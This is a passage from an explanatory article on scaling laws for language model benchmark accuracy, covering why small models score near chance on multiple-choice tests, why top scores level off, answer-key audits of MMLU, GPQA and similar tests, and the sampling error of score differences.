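The two terms make it possible to calculate what happens when a developer enlarges a model without adding data. The constants here are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from a real fit. With N in billions of parameters and D in billions of tokens:

−log Q = 0.6 / √N + 5 / √D

With 100B tokens, the data term is 5 / 10, or 0.5, regardless of model size. With 400B tokens, it is 0.25.

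| Parameters | Size term | Q with 100B tokens | Q with 400B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.60 | 33% | 43% |
| 4B | 0.30 | 45% | 58% |
| 16B | 0.15 | 52% | 67% |
| 64B | 0.075 | 56% | 72% |
| 256B | 0.0375 | 58% | 75% |
| unlimited | 0 | 61% | 78% |

With 100B tokens, the first fourfold increase in size adds 12 points and the last one in the table adds 2. By 16B parameters, the data term is more than three times the size term, so a larger model can remove only a small part of what limits the score. With four times the compute, a developer with a 16B model could gain 4 points by training a 64B model on the same data, or 15 points by training the 16B model on four times the data.

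A constant data term might explain part of the flattening in Qwen3.5, whose token counts are unknown. A single power law in N clearly does not fit that family, because the exponent that fits its MMLU-Pro scores is above 0.8 for each step up to 4B parameters but only about 0.24 between 4B and 27B. Krajewski and colleagues tested their law only on base models with one training recipe, and they warn that post-training may require a different formula.

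The law also has no counterpart to E, so it allows any test score to reach 100% with enough parameters and data. The rounded MMLU constants of Bhagia and colleagues give a limit of about 77% in the ranked format. Neither limit is reliable, because both extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formulas. Krajewski and colleagues describe a version of their law with a limit below 100%, for tests that contain wrong or ambiguous questions.

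### Which method predicts better

Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-stage method on their own models. Its average error was 4.7 points with a sigmoid in the second stage and 4.4 with a straight line, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. They explain that the second stage magnifies errors from the first. These averages match the results for only five of the 12 tests, all multiple choice, so the comparison probably leaves out mathematics, programming and factual recall.

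Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. They merged their two stages into one formula for accuracy, and its predictions were worse on four of eight tests, including MMLU. But they had to fit that formula's seven constants to only the 16 finished models. The direct law has two constants, or four in the general version, and Krajewski and colleagues had many more training runs. The number of constants and data points may therefore explain the conflicting results better than whether a method uses loss.

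The error figures from the two papers are not comparable either, because Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to models with 6.7 times as much compute, while Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated to about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model. No one has shown that the direct law works for extrapolations that large.

### Laws that cover many developers

Both methods require a set of small models trained with the same recipe as the large one, which usually only its developer can provide. Outsiders can instead fit a law to the published scores of models from many developers. A common starting point is:

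Score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(α + β log C)

Here γ is the chance level and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If α and β are the same for every family, the law can predict a new model's accuracy from its compute alone, but it ignores differences in data and training methods. Fitting α and β separately for each family requires several models per family, and many families have only three to five.

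*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) reduced the number of constants by using the fact that scores on different tests tend to rise together. A few underlying capabilities account for most of the differences between about 100 public models, and families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Ruan used scores on simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The method needs scores from the target model, so it can predict that model's score on a new test but not the result of a future training run.

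Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, designed a law for models that do not exist yet. It treats each test score as the result of a few skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. For family i and skill k:

Skill = αᵢₖ + β₁ₖ log N + β₂ₖ log D + β₃ₖ (log N × log D)

The three β constants are the same for all families, and only the starting level αᵢₖ differs. The last term lets the benefit of more data depend on model size. An S-shaped curve then converts a weighted sum of the skills into the score on each test.

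Sloth predicts a 70B model's score from that model's parameter count, its number of training tokens and the scores of at least one smaller model from the same family. If the smaller model has more of a skill than its size and data would suggest, Sloth raises the prediction for the 70B model by the same amount on the skill scale. This assumes that a family's advantage stays constant as its models grow. A family that distils only its small models would break the assumption, because their scores would make the family look more efficient than it is.

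Maia Polo and colleagues collected data on 30 families and 12 tests, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and tested Sloth by leaving out one family at a time. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a simpler law based on size and tokens. This shows that Sloth can predict scores for an unfamiliar family, but not necessarily for a later generation, since the families used to fit it could be as recent as the one left out. A new generation with better training has its own starting level, which nobody can estimate until its first model is out.

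Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested stability over time more directly. They estimated the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. They fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of that compute, penalising a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that about 98% of models fall on or below the curve. The only input for a new model is the compute used to train its base model.

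The data include about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 newly tested ones. For 10²⁴ training operations, the estimated upper limit is 56.3% on MMLU-Pro and 42.4% on GPQA. These limits apply only to scores measured with the procedure of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Qwen reports 79.1% on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3.5-4B in thinking mode, although a 4B model would need about 42T training tokens to use 10²⁴ operations.

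Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next period. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two reasoning tests, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the curve, and the limit kept rising.

The 2-point figure is less impressive than it sounds. Averaged over six tests, a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points, while the sigmoid missed it by 2.2. On a measure that also counts how far each score lies from the curve, the sigmoid did about 21% better than the flat line. The periods were also close together, since all but the first lasted only three months and the last ended in March 2025. The newly tested models, released up to March 2026, provide stronger evidence. The older curves still held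 as an upper limit for them, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

A law based on compute alone also cannot isolate the effect of parameter count. With 10²⁴ operations, a developer could train a 91B model on 20 tokens per parameter or a 13B model on about 12.8T tokens, and the curve gives both the same limit. In the ladder experiment, replacing N and D with compute raised the error in the predicted MMLU loss from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13B model. Choosing a model size therefore requires a formula with separate terms for parameters and data.

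### The dispute over reliability

Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict test accuracy reliably. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for where the regular relation between loss and compute breaks down (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). Across five model families and 12 multiple-choice tests, they measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute.

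On ARC-Challenge, the probability of the correct answer rose steadily with compute, with a rank correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues then divided this probability by the total probability of all the options, so the score also depended on the wrong answers. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation with compute further.

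Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

Bhagia and colleagues tried including the wrong options in their intermediate loss. This made the conversion from loss to accuracy more precise on average, but the full method's errors on MMLU grew to 9.0 and 10.4 points. The new loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it became large errors in accuracy. On PIQA, a difference of less than 0.05 in this loss separates random guessing from 83% accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem right about the cause of the problem, but their explanation has not yet led to a better formula.

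Their results do not rule out accurate predictions for a whole test, because they studied individual questions, while the scaling laws predict averages over hundreds or thousands of them. Irregular changes on single questions can partly cancel out in the average, which may help explain why MMLU, with 14,000 test questions, was among the most predictable tests in the ladder experiment.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

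That 39% depends on a strict definition of "predictable". Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score was close to a straight-line function of a transformed loss. They classed sudden, sigmoid-like improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve. An S-shaped formula could fit some of those tasks, but only with data from models beyond the flat part. Tasks on which larger models do worse would remain a problem for every formula discussed here.

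They also found that small changes in an experiment can alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer options and differed in other details. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

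The Apple results address only part of this criticism. They show that accuracy on 12 common tests can follow a simple law when the data mixture and training recipe stay the same. The direct law also uses compute instead of loss, so it doesn't require choosing a text on which to measure loss. Krajewski and colleagues repeated the experiment with 44 compute budgets and a different dataset, and the law fitted well on the eight tests where models scored more than 10 points above chance. On mathematics and programming, models trained on that dataset stayed at chance, so there was no trend to fit.

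But the 12 tests are not a random sample of the kind of tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined, so good results on them do not show that the 39% figure is wrong. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the simpler law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the region where sudden improvement begins. They acknowledge that predictions are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and that reliability depends on the data mixture. Lourie and colleagues describe the laws as unreliable under current practice and think better methods might help.

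By August 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what small training runs can reveal about large ones, concludes that carefully chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity. It also cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore predict many test scores fairly well, but someone comparing published models from different companies usually cannot keep it fixed.

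## Why the smallest models score near chance

The formulas in the previous section work best once models score clearly above chance, which many older models never did. Ai2 points out that Pythia's largest model, with 12B parameters, still scores around chance on MMLU. According to *Olmicro*, the model also solves fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

Recent models with far fewer than 12B parameters easily beat chance on MMLU. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured 54.4% for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, or 39% after correction for chance. That model has a twentieth of Pythia-12B's parameters.

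Training compute predicts benchmark accuracy better than parameter count does, but not reliably. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models and found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat up to about 3.2 × 10²² training operations, then rose sharply. Their compute figures imply that each Pythia model was trained on about 300B tokens, which puts Pythia-12B at about 2.2 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold.

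The smallest Olmicro model, with 275M parameters, used less than a twentieth of Pythia-12B's compute, yet Ai2 reports that it answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. This result covers several tests, so it isn't directly comparable to an MMLU score. Olmicro trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 for Pythia-12B, and on newer data, some of which may resemble exam questions. The point where scores rise above chance therefore seems to depend on the training recipe as well as on size and compute.

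### Linking an answer to a letter

A model that can answer a question can still score at chance on a multiple-choice test, because it must also pick the letter that matches its answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) illustrates this with a question that needs no outside knowledge. The model is told that corn is yellow and asked what colour corn is, with yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. It has to identify yellow as the answer, find it in the list and then give "A" a higher probability than the other three letters. Connecting the answer to its letter is called symbol binding. The title of *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the same two stages.

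A model that cannot do this may still pick one letter more often than the others. If it always picks A, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 25% regardless of how much it has learned about the subject.

Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, measured symbol binding separately from knowledge. They put a question's four options in all 24 possible orders and calculated the share of orders in which the model picked its most frequent answer. A model that always picks A scores 25%, because each answer is in position A in six of the 24 orders. A model that binds perfectly scores 100%, even if it picks the same wrong answer every time. They found that including solved examples in the prompt raised the score consistently across models. They also suggest that training on computer code helps, since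 code often uses a short name or number to refer to an item in a list.

A model that has started to link answers to letters can still score at chance for a while, because its accuracy changes only when the right letter becomes more probable than all the others. Suppose a model with no knowledge gives A a probability of 40%, B 25%, C 20% and D 15% on every question. If training adds the same number of percentage points to the right letter on every question and takes them equally from the other three, the model still always chooses A until the gain exceeds 11.25 points. Up to then it scores 25%, provided the right answers are spread evenly across the four letters.

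Adding 10 percentage points to the right letter's probability on every question leaves accuracy at 25%, because A is still the most likely letter. When B is right, for example, B gets 35% and A gets 36.7%. On questions where they are the right answer, B overtakes A at 11.25 extra points, C overtakes it at 15 and D at 18.75, so accuracy climbs from 25% to 100% between 11.25 and 18.75 points. Real models are more accurate on some questions than others, which smooths out these steps, but accuracy can still stay flat while the probability of the right answer rises.

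### Scoring the answer text instead

Evaluators can avoid the letters with answer-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, which is the ranked classification from the ladder experiment. It compares the probabilities of the option texts without showing the model the list. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options therefore cannot affect the result.

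*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of scoring each answer separately by its probability. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so evaluators usually divide the log probability by the answer's length. The method also cannot handle an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only next to the others.

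Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 22 models with 0.6B to 24B parameters. The table shows MMLU accuracy for some of their base models when the prompt includes five solved examples.

| Model | By letter | By answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 51.7 |
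| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 | 58.7 |

Between the 1B and 3B Llama models, accuracy rises by 24 points (about 15 per doubling of parameters) when the models choose letters, but by only 5 points (about 3 per doubling) when evaluators score the answer text. Most of the sharp rise in this family therefore depends on the answer format. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than the 1B Llama model but does much better with letters than with answer text, so the size at which models can use the letter format varies between models.

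The answer-text column is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because many MMLU questions ask "which of the following" is true, and a model can hardly answer them without seeing the options. This lowers the scores of large models, so the column rises too slowly with parameter count. Knowledge probably grows gradually, at a rate between those shown in the two columns.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between scoring by letter and scoring by answer text to the type of task, not to model size. Averaged over all 22 models, with no solved examples in the prompt, scoring by letter gave higher results on MMLU (63.6% against 40.1%) and on four other question-answering tests. Scoring by answer text gave higher results on tests that ask for the natural continuation of a passage, such as HellaSwag (70.8% against 34.4%). Even a 24B base model, Mistral-Small-24B, scored 25.2% on HellaSwag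 by letter and 81.0% by answer text.

Lee and colleagues' detailed results suggest that size also matters, because larger models learn the letter format from fewer examples. With a single solved example, Mistral-Small-24B's letter score on HellaSwag rose to 74.6%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.2% to 50.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 25.1% to 40.5%, while Llama-3.2-1B was still at 25.7% after ten examples. The 1B model had relevant knowledge, since it got about 63% when scored by answer text. In all three model families they tested, the base models' letter scores with one example rose with each increase in size.

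Examples in the prompt can lower a small model's score. Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU score fell from 42.3% with no examples to 33.4% with five when it was scored on the answer letter, but rose from 34.1% to 36.9% when it was scored on the answer text. A small model's score can therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

The format can greatly affect a comparison between models of similar size, as published ARC-Challenge scores collected by Gu and colleagues show. With 25 solved examples, the newer Llama-3-8B led Llama-2-7B by 7 points (60.2% to 53.1%) when scored on answer text and by 25 points (78.6% to 53.7%) when scored on answer letters.

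### Easy and hard questions

The format is not the only possible explanation for the flat stretch on MMLU. Wu and Lo looked at whether an average that barely changes could hide opposite trends on different questions. To see small changes that accuracy misses, they used a score based on the probability of the right letter. For question t:

pₜ = probability of the right letter / total probability of all the option letters

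Score = −(1/K) × Σ (pₜ − 1)²

Here K is the number of questions, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. This is called the target-conditioned Brier score, after a standard measure for probability forecasts. It runs from −1, when the model gives the right letter no probability, to 0, when the model gives that letter all the probability. A model that gives each of four letters 25% scores −0.5625.

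Wu and Lo rated each question's difficulty by the average score of the models below the compute threshold, the point where overall accuracy starts to rise sharply. They then divided the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. As compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and later rose in a U shape, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and then rose steadily. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions started rising again near the threshold.

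In this invented example, the questions fall into two groups of equal size. Within each group, the model assigns the same probability to the correct letter on every question.

| Model | Easy: probability | Easy: score | Hard: probability | Hard: score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least compute) | 30% | −0.490 | 20% | −0.640 | −0.565 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.360 | 12% | −0.774 | −0.567 |
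| 3 | 32% | −0.462 | 18% | −0.672 | −0.567 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.250 | 25% | −0.563 | −0.406 |
| 5 (most compute) | 80% | −0.040 | 50% | −0.250 | −0.145 |

The first three models have almost the same average accuracy, although the second is much better than the first on easy questions and much worse on hard ones. The fourth model is better than the third on both easy and hard questions, and its average is much higher.

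Wu and Lo suggest that accuracy on hard questions falls at first as models scale because the questions contain a distraction. One question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". In their account, a very weak model guesses at random, a somewhat better one responds to the topic but misses the negation, and a good one responds to both.

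Wu and Lo compare the dip on easy questions to "double descent", a pattern in which a neural network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. They did not test whether the same mechanism causes the dip.

The grouping method may also produce part of the pattern. The difficulty ratings came from the same models whose scores were plotted, so some "easy" questions may be ones where weak models happened to prefer the right letter. One question in the easiest group asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The models gave options A to D average probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, which looks more like a preference for early letters or high percentages than knowledge of 1930s opinion.

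Twelve sample questions that Wu and Lo published are also consistent with this explanation. When asked what is made from cacao seeds, Pythia-70M gave chocolate a probability of 37%, Pythia-160M gave it 71% and Pythia-1B gave it 32%. On all 12 questions, the 1B model spread its probability more evenly over the answer letters than the 160M model did. If models first become more confident in arbitrary guesses and then less confident, scores will rise and then fall on questions where the guesses are right, and fall and then rise where they are wrong. This could happen without any change in knowledge. Wu and Lo chose the samples to illustrate their pattern, so the samples are weak evidence either way. Rating difficulty with a separate set of models would be a better test.

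Wu and Lo found this pattern to varying degrees on six tests where accuracy rises suddenly, but not on ARC or HellaSwag, where accuracy improves steadily. When they repeated the analysis with plain accuracy, the easy questions still showed the rise and dip, but the U-shape on hard questions mostly disappeared. Accuracy on the hardest group fell to nearly zero, well below chance, and stayed there.

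Wu and Lo improved prediction by splitting the questions into three groups by difficulty, fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, and averaging the two. With data only from models below the threshold, this method predicted the rise in MMLU accuracy, while a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But they already knew the threshold when they chose which models to include. When they stopped at about 2.0 × 10²² operations instead of 3.2 × 10²², their preferred version no longer predicted the MMLU rise well.

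### Whether the jump comes from the metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and appears suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness usually comes from how researchers measure performance. They found that most reported cases involved tests that were multiple-choice or required an exact string of text.

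If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, answers correctly 2.8% of the time. At 80% per token, this rises to 10.7%, and at 90% to 34.9%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. This effect does not apply to MMLU, where an answer is a single letter, but giving the right letter a higher probability still does not raise accuracy unless that letter becomes the model's top choice. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommended continuous measures, such as the Brier score or the number of edits needed to correct an answer.

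This explains only some of the jumps. When Wu and Lo replaced accuracy with their Brier-type score, the jump disappeared on questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and on an arithmetic test. They also tried a version that used the right letter's probability without dividing by the total for all the letters. That removed the jump in arithmetic, but MMLU scores still stayed flat and then rose sharply.

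In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tests, including MMLU, models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold. The threshold remained when they used continuous measures of performance. Models of different sizes trained on the same data began to improve at about the same loss. More or better data can bring a small model to a low loss, which is consistent with some recent models under 1B parameters beating Pythia-12B. However, loss values from different datasets are not directly comparable, so the threshold cannot predict when another developer's models will rise above chance.

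In the philosophical paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the debate over metrics and loss thresholds misses the point. Havlík calls abilities emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple units and cannot be derived from the behaviour of any one of them. This could be true whether MMLU scores rise suddenly or gradually. Havlík also considers it practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability, which is harder to reconcile with the ladder experiment's accurate MMLU predictions.

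Those predictions offer the best evidence of what changes suddenly. They relied on answer-text scores, which improved steadily in small models that were still near chance at choosing a letter. A continuous measure based on letters, such as Wu and Lo's, cannot detect this earlier progress if the model has not yet learned to link answers to letters. The jump on MMLU therefore seems real, but it is probably mostly in the ability to use the test format, while the knowledge behind the answers grows more gradually.

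## Why scores level off at the top

Leading models now score so high on the older knowledge tests that their scores differ little. On MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1% by early 2026, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Among open-weight models, OpenEvals' *HF Hub Benchmark Dashboard* showed MiniMax-M2.1, with 229B parameters, and Intern-S2-Preview, with only 36B, tied at 88% on September 6, 2026. On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. SuperGPQA leaves more room for improvement. Qwen reported a score of 70.4% for its largest Qwen3.5 model in February 2026.

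Scores level off near the top partly because few questions remain for a better model to get right. Some answer keys also contain errors, so even a perfect model would lose points. Sampling error makes the small remaining gains hard to distinguish from luck, though it does not lower scores.

### Running out of questions

Item response theory, a method from the design of human exams, describes each question by how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply it to language models. For a model with ability θ:

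P(right) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the scaling laws, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c is roughly the chance level. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key, which should be close to 1 for a sound question.

In this invented test, 60% of the questions are easy (b = 0), 30% are medium (b = 2) and 10% are hard (b = 4), with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1.

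| Ability θ | Easy | Medium | Hard | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 34% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the score rises by 35 points, then 21, then 8. In the last step, the model is still improving quickly on hard questions, but the test has too few of them to raise the total much.

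Gains in percentage points understate progress near the top. Qwen3.5-9B scores 82.5% on MMLU-Pro and the 397B model scores 87.8%, a gain of only 5.3 points. But the error rate falls from 17.5% to 12.2%, a 30% reduction. A model that improved from 50% to 65% would also make 30% fewer errors, but would gain 15 points. If flawed answer keys make 6% of the questions impossible to get right, the avoidable error rate falls from 11.5% to 6.2%, a 46% reduction.

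### The MMLU-Redux audit

The best-known check of answer keys is MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions per subject. They judged whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key marked that option. Where they could, they looked up the original source. Gema and colleagues weighted the results by the size of each subject to estimate error rates for MMLU as a whole.

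| Problem | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Key marks the wrong option | 1.42% |
| Total | 6.49% |

The paper also gives a figure of more than 9%, but its own counts do not support this. They add up to 338 flawed questions out of 5,700, or 5.9% before weighting.

Virology has the most flawed questions, 57 out of 100, including 33 where the key marks the wrong option. The option marked correct for one question is to send the US Army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Logical fallacies has 26 flawed questions and college chemistry has 25. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original source, and part of the question ended up as option A while option D was lost. Nine subjects, including philosophy and high school geography, had no errors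 in the sample.

Flawed questions in professional law affect the overall MMLU score more than those in virology, because law has 1,534 questions and virology has 166. With 18 flawed questions per 100, law accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors in MMLU, and virology accounts for about 10%. In 11 of the 18 flawed law questions, more than one option is correct. Many law questions are also based on US law but don't specify the jurisdiction.

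These counts involve some judgement. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five of the subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. On whether a question contained an error, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality.

Correcting for the errors changes scores a lot in the worst subjects. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on the questions without errors, and its rank rose from 16th to joint first. The change in rank is smaller than it looks because the first ranking covers at least 56 models and the second only ten. The errors cannot explain some of the other results. GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, although it had originally missed only 9% of the questions. The scores before and after probably come from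 different test runs.

### The ceiling that flawed questions set

If a share e of the keys is wrong and a perfect model always gives the true answer, its score is:

Maximum score = 1 − e

With e at 6.49%, the maximum on MMLU would be 93.5%. That is too low, because a model can still match the key on many flawed questions. If two options are equally good, for example, it has about an even chance of choosing the one in the key. A more careful version gives each type of flaw its own share eᵢ and its own probability pᵢ of matching the key:

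Maximum score = 1 − Σ eᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

On MMLU, a perfect model's chance of matching the answer key is 0 when the key marks the wrong option, about 1/4 when no option is correct and about 1/2 when two are. These three types of error lower its score by 2.7 points. Another 2.91% of questions have unclear wording or options. The model loses no points on these if it can always guess what the examiner meant, and 2.2 points if it has to pick at random. The maximum score is therefore between about 95% and 97%.

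*Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tests knowledge of UK public health guidance. Reviewers checked 800 of its questions and estimated that 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid. Most of these had two equally good answers, so a model choosing between them would match the answer key about half the time. The paper therefore puts the maximum achievable score at about 97%.

Wrong answer keys also narrow the gap between models. Suppose one model answers 80% of sound four-option questions correctly and another answers 90%, and 5% of the keys are wrong. The stronger model picks the true answer more often, so it loses more points on the miskeyed questions. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, the models score 76.3% and 85.7%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.3. This calculation doesn't apply to a model that has memorised the keys, including the wrong ones. Gema and colleagues suspect such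 memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones.

Krajewski and colleagues add a ceiling to their accuracy law with one more constant, E:

−log Q = A / C^α + E

As compute C grows, the first term approaches zero and Q approaches e^(−E), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. A ceiling of 95% means E is about 0.05. The version with separate terms for parameters and data includes the same extra constant.

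The fitted ceilings are only partly believable. For seven of the 12 tests, the ceiling was 100%. Krajewski and colleagues consider the ceilings of 90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, meaningful. They reject the 77.6% for Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns, and the 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions, because none of the models used in the fit came close to a perfect score on either. It is hard to estimate where a curve will level off before it does. Checking the answer keys by hand is a better way to find the ceiling.

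### Audits of the harder tests

GPQA Diamond should have few wrong answer keys, since a question qualified only if both expert checkers agreed with its key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts, most with doctorates in the field, review all 198 questions. They disagreed with the answer key on seven (3.5%), which suggests a maximum score of about 96.5%. Land and Bikel used a statistical method and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions (3.6%). According to the website LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

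GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% corresponds to about seven missed questions. These may not be the seven that the experts doubted, but the test has almost no room left for higher scores. The estimate that 8% of the questions are invalid now looks too high, unless models often match the answer key on invalid questions. LabIndex lists human expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, well below that of the best models.

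Land and Bikel's method uses the ceiling d from the formula above. For each question, they fit the answers of 114 models twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer, which suggests that the key is wrong. They applied this to 20,986 questions from seven tests, most of which require a model to judge which of several responses is best. Of the 200 most suspicious questions outside GPQA, 95% had wrong keys. To decide which keys were wrong, they had GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models, so the check could share some of the tested models' mistakes.

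Land and Bikel traced some of the errors they found to MMLU-Pro, which was not among the seven tests. Later tests had copied its questions along with their wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel give no error rate for MMLU-Pro itself, but it is probably not much above 10%, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score of 90.1% would otherwise be hard to reach.

A single audit can also miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistics to pick out 50 suspicious questions at a time for an expert to review. In GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the expert found 16 invalid questions that earlier revisions had missed.

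*From Small to Large*, a medical audit from November 2026, suggests that many of the questions models still miss are flawed. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing how the 12 tested models had answered. A second reviewer defended the published key each time, and a question stayed flagged only if that reviewer also ended up rejecting the key. All 12 models had missed 107 of the questions. At least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer on 94 of these, and 59 of those 94, nearly two-thirds, stayed flagged. However, the audit relied on models, and clinicians have yet to review the results.

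Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The only change was that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with the larger V4 Pro, moved 0.3 points ahead of it. Flawed answer keys therefore seem to affect how high scores can go much more than how models rank.

### Which size differences are larger than chance

For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is:

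SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is 0.3 points at 88% on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and 2.8 points at 80% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and a gap of less than about twice that could easily be due to chance. The table shows each gain in points for the Qwen3.5 family, followed by its standard error.

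| Step | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 9B | 3.4 ± 0.5 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 5.5 ± 4.1 |
| 9B to 27B | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.4 | 3.8 ± 3.7 |
| 27B to 122B | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 3.5 |
| 122B to 397B | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

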